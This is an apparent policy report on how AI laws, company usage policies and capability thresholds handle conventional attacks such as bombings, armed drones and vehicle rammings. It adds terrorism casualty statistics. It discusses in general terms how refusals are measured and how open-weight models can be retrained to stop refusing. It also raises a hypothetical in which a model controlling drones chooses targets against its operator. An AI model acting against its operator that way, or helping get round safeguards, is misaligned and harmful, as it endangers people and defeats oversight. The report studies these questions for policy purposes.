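The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), the current text of the RAISE Act's definitions, has the same minimum severity, three provisions and exclusion for public information as SB 53, so each of the two invented attacks gets the same result under both laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

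The amendment lowered the act's casualty threshold but narrowed the types of attack it covers. The earlier bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured. The bombing, which killed 60, would have met it only if at least 40 survivors were seriously injured. But the bill's provision on autonomous conduct covered any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as "the solicitation or aiding and abetting of such a crime".

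A prosecutor could have used those words against the developer of a chatbot that helped a bomber, but would have had to show that the chatbot acted "with no meaningful human intervention", which is hard to say of a program answering a user's questions. The bill also made a developer responsible for harm that another person inflicted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the attacker's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means. The developer would probably not have been responsible if the bomber had asked the chatbot only a few minor questions, but might have been if the bomber had depended on it throughout.

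The amended act drops all of this, along with the earlier bill's ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

New York's act has some stronger powers than California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and that penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may impose further reporting or publication requirements. The office might use that power to ask developers about conventional attacks, but nobody has yet tested whether the power extends beyond the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

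### The open clause in SB 1047

The definition of "critical harm" in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) could include attacks that the bill did not list. It covered mass casualties from CBRN weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that committed a crime, or aided and abetted one, with limited human oversight. A final clause added "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity". Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation.

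The bombing could have come under the final clause. Most people would call sixty deaths mass casualties, but the bill set no minimum number for the term, so a developer could have disputed it. The bombing would also have counted only if the chatbot had "materially enabled" the deaths. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the outcome would have depended on how much the chatbot added to published material.

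SB 1047 would have covered the drone attack more easily than SB 53 does, because it required only that the model act with "limited" human oversight. It would have mattered less that a man chose the target before leaving the drones to the model. The bill also covered property damage from a wide range of crimes, so it would have included the $2 billion attack on electrical equipment.

An earlier draft had a test closer to the companies' idea of uplift. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described it as covering harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". For conventional attacks, this test is more useful than a list of weapons, because a bombing would count only if it would have been much harder without the model. The test would have been harder to apply, though, because someone would have had to estimate what the attacker could have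 done without the model.

An open clause makes developers guess which harms a court would consider comparable to a chemical attack or a major cyberattack. A wrong guess could have had serious consequences under SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The same uncertainty would matter less under SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. California's lawmakers could have kept the open clause when they weakened the duties, but they narrowed it too.

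### The EU's code of practice

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models a way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The code sets no minimum number of deaths. A signatory must always assess four "specified" risks, which CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists as CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also list other risks its model could pose, drawing on information about serious incidents and near misses, among other sources, and decide which of them are "systemic".

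The appendices allow for conventional attacks to be included in that list. In the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the broad types of risk include risks to safety and public security, such as threats to critical infrastructure. The dangerous abilities that a developer must consider include CBRN capabilities "and other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". "Such" could mean weapons of comparable destructiveness, which would exclude most bombs, or it could mean weapons in general. Under the code, signatories should resolve doubts about this appendix in good faith, considering both the probability and the severity of harm. Terrorists often use bombs, so the probability of harm is a reason to include them.

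To count as systemic, though, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning through the businesses and users that rely on the model. A developer could reasonably conclude that help with bombs does not meet the first condition if older models and published manuals are nearly as useful. That conclusion would be harder to defend if tests showed that only the developer's newest model could guide a novice through the difficult steps. The case that the risk could spread at scale would also be stronger, because a great many people could use that model.

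Once a developer accepts that a risk is systemic, its duties are much heavier than in California. It must write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and justify the level of risk it will accept. If the risk exceeds that level, the developer may not go ahead until it has dealt with the risk. For risks outside the four specified ones, it can use other criteria if capability thresholds are unsuitable. That flexibility suits explosives, where a fixed level of model ability may be a poor guide to whether an attacker can obtain materials.

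Whether the drone attack counts as loss of control depends on whether the drones did what the man who launched them wanted. If they did, the attack was deliberate misuse, and the developer would have had to identify that risk on its own. If the model chose targets against its operator's wishes, the attack would fall under loss of control, which every signatory has to assess.

The code's reporting duties after an attack do not depend on the developer's list of risks. A signatory must send an initial report within 10 days of learning that its model directly or indirectly led to a death, or of suspecting so "with reasonable likelihood". The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties apply whatever the weapon, so the bombing and the drone attack would both require a report if they came within the EU's jurisdiction, as would physical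 sabotage that permanently disabled a power system. Signatories also commit to looking for such cases in police and media reports. A single bombing could therefore bring conventional attacks into a developer's next risk assessment, even if the developer had never considered them.

### China's mention of missiles

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The American laws do not mention missiles. Because a missile can carry conventional explosives, the framework's wording extends slightly beyond CBRN.

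The framework's mention of missiles does little to cover the two invented attacks. A homemade bomb is not a missile, and an explosive drone works much like one only if it flies into its target rather than dropping a charge and returning. The framework is also guidance, so mentioning missiles does not create a reporting duty like those in California, New York and the EU code.

### What government testers look for

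Government testers can examine dangers that no statute lists. In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). It brought together agencies to research and test advanced models in fields including CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities".

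That phrase could cover explosives and armed drones, but it fits a defence ministry's concerns better than a police force's. A test of whether a model helps an army design a better missile would reveal little about whether it helps one person build a bomb. The term "critical infrastructure" is similarly broad, since it could cover physical sabotage, hacking or both.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A month later the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which used the wider grouping CBRNE and so included explosives among the weapons that advanced models might help people develop. The plan recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of national security risks alongside agencies with expertise in CBRNE and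 cyberattacks. The federal government has therefore gone further on explosives than either state, at least on paper.

The TRAINS taskforce continued after the name change. Tech Jacks Solutions' *US CAISI TRAINS Taskforce Reaches 10-Agency Milestone* (2026), a brief trade report, says the taskforce had more than ten member federal agencies in May 2026, including the Departments of Defense and Energy. With the Defense Department as a member, the taskforce could work on conventional weapons, but a membership list is weak evidence of what it tests.

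The British government also widened its testers' remit in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a criminal misuse team. The team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and counter-terrorism, to research a range of crime and security issues. The government's examples of AI-enabled crime were fraud and child sexual abuse. The team's brief is wide enough to include bombings and vehicle attacks, which the Home Office already deals with, but the announcement did not mention either.

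## Who handles explosives and attack planning inside AI companies

Asking ChatGPT or Claude to help plan a truck bombing would break either service's rules, even though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold for bombs. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on 20 November, ban "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". They also ban terrorism, violence and destroying other people's property.

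The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026, is more detailed. It bans users from designing or producing explosives, and lists "explosive or improvised explosive devices" in the same clause as CBRN weapons. Other clauses forbid users to arm drones or vehicles, or to help destroy power grids, water treatment plants or transport systems. None mentions driving a truck into a crowd, but a ban on facilitating "any act of violence" would cover it, so the policy covers all four conventional methods.

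Anthropic also requires safeguards when Claude controls a drone or similar hardware without a person approving its actions. Someone qualified must be able to watch the machine and stop it, and the machine must stop or remain in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. These requirements help prevent accidents more than attacks, because an attacker would ignore them.

Both companies can relax their rules for approved government customers. For other customers, Anthropic's ban on designing explosives has no stated exception for lawful work. Read literally, it would prevent a firm that makes blasting charges for quarries from using Claude to improve them. Anthropic lets vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for looser filters, but it does not mention a similar programme for explosives.

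### When the rules named high-yield explosives

Anthropic already forbade users to produce or design "weapons, explosives, dangerous materials" before September 2025, according to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. The version that took effect that month, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, added a clause listing "high-yield explosives" alongside biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Usage policy update* (2025), summarised changes on cybersecurity, politics and law enforcement but did not mention the new clause. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) included the words "conventional weapons or CBRNE" by 29 October that year.

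Anthropic's 2026 text covers explosive devices of any size. It drops the term "high-yield", which left unclear how powerful a bomb had to be. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company described most of the changes as clarifications and said they drew on misuse it had seen over the previous year, including in weapons development.

### Anthropic's openings for weapons specialists

Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026), published in March, reported that major AI firms were recruiting explosives experts. The story was based on Anthropic's advertisement for a *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026). The specialist would design tests of what Claude can do with explosives and chemical weapons, work out how attackers might misuse it, and review users' conversations for violations. They would also respond quickly to dangerous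 requests and help engineers build detection systems. Anthropic wanted at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence, along with knowledge of dirty bombs, and offered $245,000 to $285,000 a year.

The advertisement doesn't name a team, but the duties match those of Safeguards, the group that writes and enforces Anthropic's usage policy. Two later openings were explicitly in Safeguards. In July the company advertised for a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026), who would read real conversations and decide whether each was harmless research or a credible attempt to hurt people. In August it sought a *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) to "own our conventional weapons work", which ranges from firearms to autonomous systems that choose and attack targets without human approval. The manager would write policy and build threat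 models and capability tests. The advertisement shows that Anthropic wanted someone to be responsible for conventional weapons, but not whether it filled the post.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent job was narrower. Semafor called the two jobs similar, but Axios reported in *Help wanted* (2026) that OpenAI's researcher would specialise in biological and chemical risks. OpenAI was therefore recruiting for a category it tracks, while Anthropic also wanted expertise in weapons its framework leaves out.

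The Jerusalem Post reported a worry that hardening a model against weapons questions may expose it to more weapons information during training and testing. Developers would have to keep sensitive test material out of later training data. They can still test what a model already knows without teaching it anything new.

### Explosives in content-safety standards

Tests that outsiders can run on a chatbot also cover explosives. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, publishes AILuminate, which covers 12 kinds of hazard with more than 24,000 test prompts per language. Half the prompts are public for practice, and the rest are kept private for the official test. According to MLCommons's *Robust Assessment Standard*, the benchmark feeds prompts to a system, records the answers and uses a set of AI models to judge whether each answer violates the standard.

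PromptRiskDB's *Indiscriminate Weapons (CBRNE)* reproduces the definition of the category of that name. Under this definition, an answer may describe such weapons or contain information about their creation and use, but it may not enable, encourage or endorse their creation. A chatbot may therefore discuss the history of truck bombings, but it may not help someone build a bomb.

To pass the MLCommons benchmark, a model must give acceptable answers, regardless of its capabilities. A weak model could therefore fail for encouraging a bomber, even though a far more capable model would pass if it refused all requests to help with a bombing. MLCommons intends the results to guide developers, inform buyers and support policymakers, but a bad result does not oblige anyone to withhold a model.

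### How policy enforcement differs from threshold testing

The usage-policy column below is based on *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic's account of its own work. The framework column is based on OpenAI's practice and the methods in METR's template.

| | Usage policy | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| What testers want to know | Whether the model's answers break the rules | Whether the model could give dangerous help |
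| When they test | Before release, followed by monitoring of real use | Before major releases, and sometimes during development |
| Who does the work | Safeguards staff and outside specialists, with AI models grading answers | Capability testers and sometimes outside bodies, with senior staff reviewing results |
| Whether they remove safeguards | No, because they are measuring how well the safeguards work | They try to, so that refusals do not hide the model's full ability |
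| Whether a result can stop release | The company may choose to wait, but the policy sets no level at which it must | Yes, until safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| What the company publishes | Results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and case studies of misuse | Thresholds in advance, test results, and sometimes a notice that a model is close to a threshold |

Anthropic says that before it launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its usage-policy testers found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. The company built new ways to detect spam, gave itself the option of disabling the tool for suspicious accounts, and went ahead with the launch. For CBRN weapons, Anthropic's framework set a more formal requirement, that safeguards protect against "persistent attempts to misuse" a model. In May 2025 the company published a report arguing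 that its safeguards met this standard.

Anthropic addresses explosives through capability testing as well as usage policy. *Building safeguards for Claude* lists high-yield explosives among the domains in which the company works with governments and private firms to test for uplift. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, a study by its Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities. The team measured how well models could write flight software for simulated drones, rather than whether they would refuse to. The best models managed the easier tasks but mostly failed the hardest.

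The study did not measure uplift directly, and it did not lead Anthropic to announce a threshold. Safeguards had already added new classifiers, AI models that detect and block requests for help with weapons development, after finding that people were misusing Claude for this purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists conventional weapons development among seven areas where the company disrupted misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. A company can thus test a model's ability without having a threshold, but then it has not said beforehand what result would make it hold the model back.

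### What OpenAI did when a model neared a threshold

OpenAI's experience with its Astra model illustrates the difference. On the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded from early tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced this the next day, while Astra was still in development, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

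The company had not established that Astra was over the threshold. Being unable to rule it out was enough for OpenAI to do the following:

- tighten security around the model, including its weights and the environments in which staff tested it;
- pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements;
- monitor every use of Astra as an agent, even in training and testing, and interrupt dangerous activity;
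- arrange for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test it.

These steps applied inside OpenAI, before any customer could have broken a usage policy. Work that met the requirements could continue during the pause.

If early tests had instead suggested that Astra could guide a novice through a truck bombing, OpenAI's framework would not have required the same steps, though the company could still have taken them. Staff who wanted a pause would have had to argue for one without a rule to cite, perhaps against colleagues eager to release the model. Outsiders would also have had no published commitment against which to judge the company's decision.

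### The Tumbler Ridge shooting and police referral

On 10 February 2026 an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured 27, according to The Standard. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. The case raises the question of when a company should report a user who seems to be thinking about violence. The attacker used a gun, but the question also applies to bombings and vehicle attacks.

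In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described how the company handled the account (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to contact the police. They decided to ban the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI then required for a referral.

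About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge suspect's chats, which had described gun-violence scenarios over several days, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Particle.news in *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police*. Edelson, a law firm highly critical of OpenAI, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that some of them wanted to. Edelson also relays OpenAI's defence that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

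OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria before the shooting, several months before O'Leary's letter. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and reviewers can refer users even if they have not discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account under these criteria if it discovered it today. Yet OpenAI contacted the police about the account only after the attack. It then found that the attacker had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The company promised to improve that system, set up direct contacts with Canadian police and periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags violence.

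Looser criteria will also lead companies to report more innocent people to the police. If one flagged user in a thousand went on to attack someone, a company that referred every flagged user would report 999 harmless people for each attacker. Human review can improve that ratio, but reviewers see only what a user types. Once a company bans a user, it can no longer monitor them unless it recognises them when they return.

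### Where monitoring works and where it cannot reach

There is a strong case for leaving familiar crimes to usage policies when the warning sign is a person's intent. Reviewers noticed a danger in the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats with ChatGPT, whereas a test of the model's knowledge of guns would not have identified the attacker. Vehicle attacks also require so little expertise that a capability test would have almost nothing to measure. Monitoring also lets a company act on a threat to one person, which falls far below a framework's severity threshold.

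Bombs and armed drones are different because an attacker may need technical help as well as the intention to kill. For these weapons, a high refusal rate is incomplete evidence of safety, because it covers only the requests that testers tried and doesn't measure how much help the model could give someone who got past the refusals. Anthropic expects new weaknesses in its safeguards to emerge. Its drone study and its plans for a conventional weapons manager partly address this gap, since both involve testing what models can do, but neither commits the company to act when a model reaches a particular level of ability.

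Usage policies are weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A user who runs such a model on their own computer can retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer cannot read the conversations, close an account or call the police. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that the open-weight models it tested, from Chinese developers, trailed the best closed models at writing drone software but could do some of the same tasks. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in stressing this danger, but developers lose control of open-weight models after release regardless of what its tests found.

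A capability threshold would not restore that control either, and it binds only the developer that adopts it. But it applies before release, when the developer can still decide to keep the weights private. Developers that plan to publish their models' weights therefore have the most reason to measure in advance how much their models help with explosives, because they will have no user accounts to monitor afterwards.

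## Deaths by attack method, and what they say about larger attacks

OpenAI's reason for tracking chemical weapons but not bombs holds only if the worst plausible bombing would kill or gravely injure far fewer people than the thousands in its definition of severe harm. Past bombings only partly support this. The deadliest truck bombings, at Sinjar in Iraq in 2007 and Mogadishu in Somalia in 2017, each killed roughly 500 people or more. The 1998 bombing of the US embassy in Nairobi killed fewer but left more than 5,200 people dead or injured. Judging how likely a larger bombing is, and how bombs compare with other weapons, requires knowing how researchers count attacks.

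### What the databases count

The best-known public record is the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, compiles from news reports and other open sources. It covers more than 200,000 incidents from 1970 to 2020. *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades* (Alruqi, 2026) lists the database's criteria for including an attack. The attackers must not be acting for a state, and they must intentionally use or threaten violence. The attack must also meet at least two of three conditions: it has a political, economic, religious or social aim; it is meant to coerce or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims; or it falls outside lawful warfare.

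For more recent years, the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) uses TerrorismTracker, a commercial database that starts in 2007. It recorded 5,582 deaths in 2,944 attacks in 2025, the lowest annual death toll in the series. The peak was 10,882 deaths in 2015.

Most of today's deadliest attacks involve guns or blades rather than bombs, although bombs have killed far more people than CBRN weapons have. Only one of the institute's descriptions of the 20 deadliest attacks of 2025 mentions a bombing, in which a suicide car bomb opened an infantry assault on the Somali town of Mahaas. Islamic State, the deadliest group, used bombs in about 16 per cent of its attacks and armed assaults in 78 per cent. According to HSToday's *Strategic Lethality*, firearms were used in 44 per cent of attacks between 2018 and 2024 in another database, from the Global Terrorism Trends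 and Analysis Center (GTTAC).

### Attacks and casualties by weapon

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) sorts 10,878 attacks by weapon. The attacks took place between 1968 and June 2006, and each killed or injured at least one person. The data came from the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT), an American body that had taken over records begun by the RAND Corporation. For each weapon, the paper reports the dead and injured together.

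In Alruqi's study of the GTD, explosive attacks killed 38 people for every 100 they wounded, while firearm attacks killed 176. About 28 per cent of bombing casualties therefore died, compared with 64 per cent of those in gun attacks. The table applies these shares to the MIPT casualties to estimate the deaths separately.

| Method | Attacks with casualties, 1968–2006 | Killed or injured | Estimated deaths | Deaths per attack | Largest event in any year |
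|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 4,869 | 92,000 | 25,000 | 5 | Sinjar, 2007, and Mogadishu, 2017: roughly 500 or more killed in each |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 19,000 | 12,000 | 3 | Hamas-led attack on Israel, 2023: 1,150 killed, mostly by gunmen |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 5,200 | At most 210 | At most 11 | Tokyo, 1995: 13 killed, about 5,500 injured |
| Vehicles | No separate category | – | – | Nice, 2016: 86 | Nice, 2016: 86 killed |
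| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 9,300 | At least 2,749 | At least 3 | New York, 11 September 2001: 2,749 killed |

The estimates for explosives and firearms, plus the deaths in New York on 11 September 2001, total about 40,000 deaths. The MIPT database records about 39,600 deaths from all weapons, so the estimates must be somewhat high, but they are the right order of magnitude.

The averages overstate how deadly bombings are because they leave out attacks that hurt nobody. Bombers often aim only to damage property, and many bombs fail. According to START, 70 per cent of attacks involving firearms outside the United States between 1970 and 2014 were lethal, compared with 28 per cent of attacks with other weapons. In the United States, the figures were 40 per cent and 4 per cent.

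The chemical and biological row depends almost entirely on one attack, in March 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The MIPT database records 5,012 casualties for that attack, 96 per cent of the row's total, but Clauset and colleagues warn that this count is too high. The other 18 attacks killed or injured 196 people, or about 11 each, compared with an average of 19 for bombings. Even if all 196 had died, chemical and biological weapons would have killed only about 210 people in 38 years, including the deaths in Tokyo. That is less than a hundredth of the estimate for explosives. The medical review *Terrorist bombing* likewise reports that bombs have killed and injured orders of magnitude more people than chemical or biological incidents have harmed.

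A month after the Tokyo attack, a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, about 13 times as many. But the sarin sent far more people to hospital. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* counted 779 attacks, and the Tokyo attack accounts for about 60 per cent of the people wounded in them. Oklahoma City would rank well above Tokyo in a framework that counts only deaths, but well below it if every injury counted. Applying OpenAI's definition, which counts deaths and grave injuries, would require judging how badly the sarin had hurt each survivor.

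The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. They caused great alarm and expense, but they killed fewer people than many attacks with a car. No group is known to have killed anyone with a dirty bomb, so past attacks can't be used to estimate deaths from radiological terrorism.

Deaths from vehicle attacks are harder to total because the six weapon categories that Clauset and colleagues used do not separate out vehicles, drones or sabotage, and ramming attacks were rare for most of the period they studied. *When a vehicle becomes a weapon* dates the first ramming attack in Israel to 1987 and describes a surge there from September 2015. In July 2016, a man drove a truck through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. The New Orleans attack of January 2025 killed 14 people, half of all deaths from terrorist attacks in the United States that year.

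*Factors Associated with the Number of Injured and Fatalities*, a study of deliberate vehicle attacks from 2000 to 2021, had to combine the GTD with a specialist database and a Wikipedia list. The last two sources include attacks by drivers who had no terrorist motive. AI developers' usage policies ban helping with vehicle attacks whatever the motive, and a count of terrorist attacks alone would understate how many people might ask a model for such help.

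### How 9/11, wars and gaps in the records change the totals

Clauset and colleagues split the attacks of 11 September 2001, the deadliest terrorist attack in history, into three events (New York, Washington and Pennsylvania). They classed these as "other" rather than explosives because hijacked airliners are an unconventional weapon. Without New York, the average for that category falls from 9.3 casualties per attack to 4.3. If airliners were classed as vehicles, New York would be the worst vehicle attack, 32 times as deadly as Nice. 9/11 is poor evidence for setting a threshold for bombs or trucks, since the attackers relied on fuel-laden aircraft and the collapse of two skyscrapers.

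The Global Terrorism Index avoids the problem by starting in 2007, but this also excludes the Oklahoma City bombing, the Tokyo sarin attack and the anthrax letters. The GTD goes back further, but its first compilers lost their records for 1993, so the main file omits that year's bombings in Bombay, which killed about 257 people, and the truck bombing of the World Trade Center. Four organisations have collected the data in turn, and START warns that apparent rises and falls around the handovers may reflect changes in method. *Regional Variation in Causes of Injuries among Terrorism Victims* adds that a record built from news reports may miss attacks in countries that restrict the press.

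Wars change the totals more than any of these gaps do. The GTD includes some massacres during civil wars and genocides, such as the killing of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda in April 1994, which the RAND and MIPT records leave out. Alruqi tested how much such events matter for knife and machete attacks. Those with complete records killed 8,690 people, but excluding Algeria and sub-Saharan Africa reduced the figure by two-thirds, to 2,907. Some of the difference comes from smaller attacks in those places, but the test shows that a global total can depend heavily on a few conflicts.

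Databases can also disagree on the number of deaths in the same year. For 2024, the Institute for Economics & Peace recorded 7,714 deaths from terrorism and GTTAC recorded 18,987, almost two and a half times as many. Some definitions count an insurgent attack on an army post as terrorism, while others count it as warfare. The gap is larger than most plausible estimates of how much AI might add to the death toll.

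Counts of explosive violence are higher still because they include attacks by armies. The research charity Action on Armed Violence (AOAV, 2026) found English-language news reports of 49,814 people killed or injured by explosive weapons in 2025, in 7,792 incidents. Civilians made up 91 per cent of these casualties. Humanity & Inclusion's *New report* (2026) summarises a separate count of at least 22,600 civilian deaths from explosive weapons that year. In that count, state forces were responsible for 85 per cent of the incidents that harmed civilians.

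Most of the harm from explosives in these figures comes from air strikes and shelling by armies that already have bombs and experts, so the figures are poor evidence about the danger that a chatbot will help an amateur. They are more relevant to the AI Now Institute's complaint that safety frameworks ignore the military use of AI.

About 99 per cent of deaths from terrorism in 2025 occurred in countries affected by conflict, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. The global total therefore consists largely of killings by organised groups with weapons, training and territory. In the West, terrorism killed 57 people that year. Attackers acting alone carried out 93 per cent of the fatal attacks there over the past five years, and they kill dozens of people in a typical year. Threat models about novices usually concern this type of attacker.

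### Why a few attacks cause so many of the deaths

A small number of attacks account for a large share of the deaths, which yearly totals don't show. Clauset and colleagues found that the sizes of terrorist attacks follow a power law, a pattern in which very large events are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. They note that if heights in the United States followed a power law with the same average, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

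The formula gives the share of attacks that reach a given size:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

Here X is the number of people an attack kills, and x_min is the cutoff above which the pattern holds. The exponent α determines how fast attacks become rarer as the death toll rises, so a lower α means more large attacks. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and found an α of about 2.4 above a cutoff of 10 deaths.

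With that exponent, each tenfold increase in the death toll multiplies the share of attacks at least that deadly by 10^−1.4, or about 0.04. Of 1,000 attacks that kill at least 10 people, about 40 would kill at least 100, and one or two would kill at least 1,000.

A small share of attacks causes a large share of the deaths. Among attacks that kill at least 10 people, about one in 630 kills at least 1,000 under the same formula, but those attacks cause 16 per cent of the deaths. Attacks that kill at least 100 cause 40 per cent. A few years without a very large attack can therefore make terrorism look much less deadly than it is over the long run. In 2025 only one attack killed more than 100 people. In 2023 the Hamas-led attack alone caused 13 per cent of the world's deaths from terrorism.

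The 4 per cent figure depends heavily on the exponent, α. When Clauset and Woodard repeated the analysis with the GTD, the best fit was an α of 2.91 above a cutoff of 39 deaths, which lowers the figure to about 1.2 per cent. For international attacks, in which the attackers and the target come from different countries, α was about 1.9, which raises the figure to about 12 per cent.

The pattern also appears for each type of weapon. Using deaths and injuries combined, Clauset and colleagues estimated an α of 2.52 for explosives and 1.5 for chemical and biological weapons. On those figures, about 3 per cent of bombings with at least 100 casualties would have at least 1,000, compared with 32 per cent of chemical or biological attacks. When α is below 2, the formula has no finite average, because the rarest attacks would be large enough to keep raising it.

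This is the best statistical support in the casualty record for treating chemical and biological weapons as a special danger, but it is weak. The estimate comes from only 19 attacks, and the casualty count for the largest, the Tokyo attack, is inflated.

### How likely is another attack on the scale of 9/11?

Clauset and Woodard asked whether the attack on New York was an outlier. They removed it from the data, fitted a curve to the remaining large attacks and used the curve to calculate how often to expect an attack that killed at least 2,749 people. They repeated this on thousands of resamplings of the data to see how much the answer varied.

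A simplified version of the calculation starts with the 994 attacks in the database that killed at least 10 people. Under the formula, each had a chance of (2,749 / 10)^−1.4, or about 0.00038, of killing at least 2,749. Multiplying that chance by 994 gives an expected 0.38 such attacks in 40 years, which implies a 32 per cent chance of at least one.

The full method gave estimates between 11 and 35 per cent, depending on the type of curve. Two alternatives to the power law, whose tails thin out faster, fitted the data about as well and gave the lower estimates of 11 and 19 per cent. The estimate using the GTD was 53 per cent, but its interval, from 12 to 85 per cent, is so wide that it adds little. None of these estimates is low enough to make an attack the size of 9/11 a statistical fluke.

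Clauset and Woodard also estimated the chance for each weapon separately:

| Weapon | Estimated chance of an attack killing at least 2,749, over 40 years | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 37% | 17–77% |
| Fire | 14% | 1–34% |
| Firearms | 12% | 2–32% |
| Chemical or biological | 2% | 0–9% |

Explosives rank first because bombings are so common that even a small chance per attack adds up. Chemical and biological weapons rank last because attackers have rarely used them, even though their attacks have the heaviest tail. If AI made chemical or biological attacks ten times as frequent, their estimate would rise from 2 per cent to about 21 per cent, still below the estimate for explosives. This calculation assumes that the new attacks would resemble the old ones, which biosecurity specialists doubt.

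The result for explosives weakens the claim that bombings are inherently too small for a catastrophic-risk framework. But the curve only describes past attacks and takes no account of physics, so it would assign a tiny chance to a homemade bomb killing a million people, which is impossible. The size of the charge and the number of people nearby limit the toll from a single bomb, and no terrorist bombing has yet killed 2,749 people. Coordinated bombings could exceed the limit on a single device, as at Sinjar, where several trucks exploded. An attack that killed or gravely injured thousands is therefore plausible but would be well outside experience. A developer that leaves out explosives should argue mainly that its model adds little, because the argument from severity is not strong enough alone.

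Clauset and Woodard estimated a 19 to 46 per cent chance of another attack on this scale between 2012 and 2021 if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, and a 4 to 12 per cent chance if they fell to 400. No such attack occurred, but that was the more likely outcome in both cases, so it neither confirms nor refutes the model.

The method assumes that the sizes of attacks are independent and that the process behind them stays the same. It also uses data only from attacks that happened, which leaves out those that police and intelligence agencies stopped. One reply to the paper, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), showed how badly such forecasts can fail by noting that an analyst in 1864 who relied only on history would have expected no US presidents to be killed in office over the next 40 years, when in fact assassins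 killed three. The reply also cited research that models terrorism in clusters, with one attack making others more likely.

A technology that changed who could carry out an attack, or how, would break the assumption that the process behind attacks stays constant. The record of past attacks is a useful baseline for attacks without AI, but it cannot show how much AI would change them.

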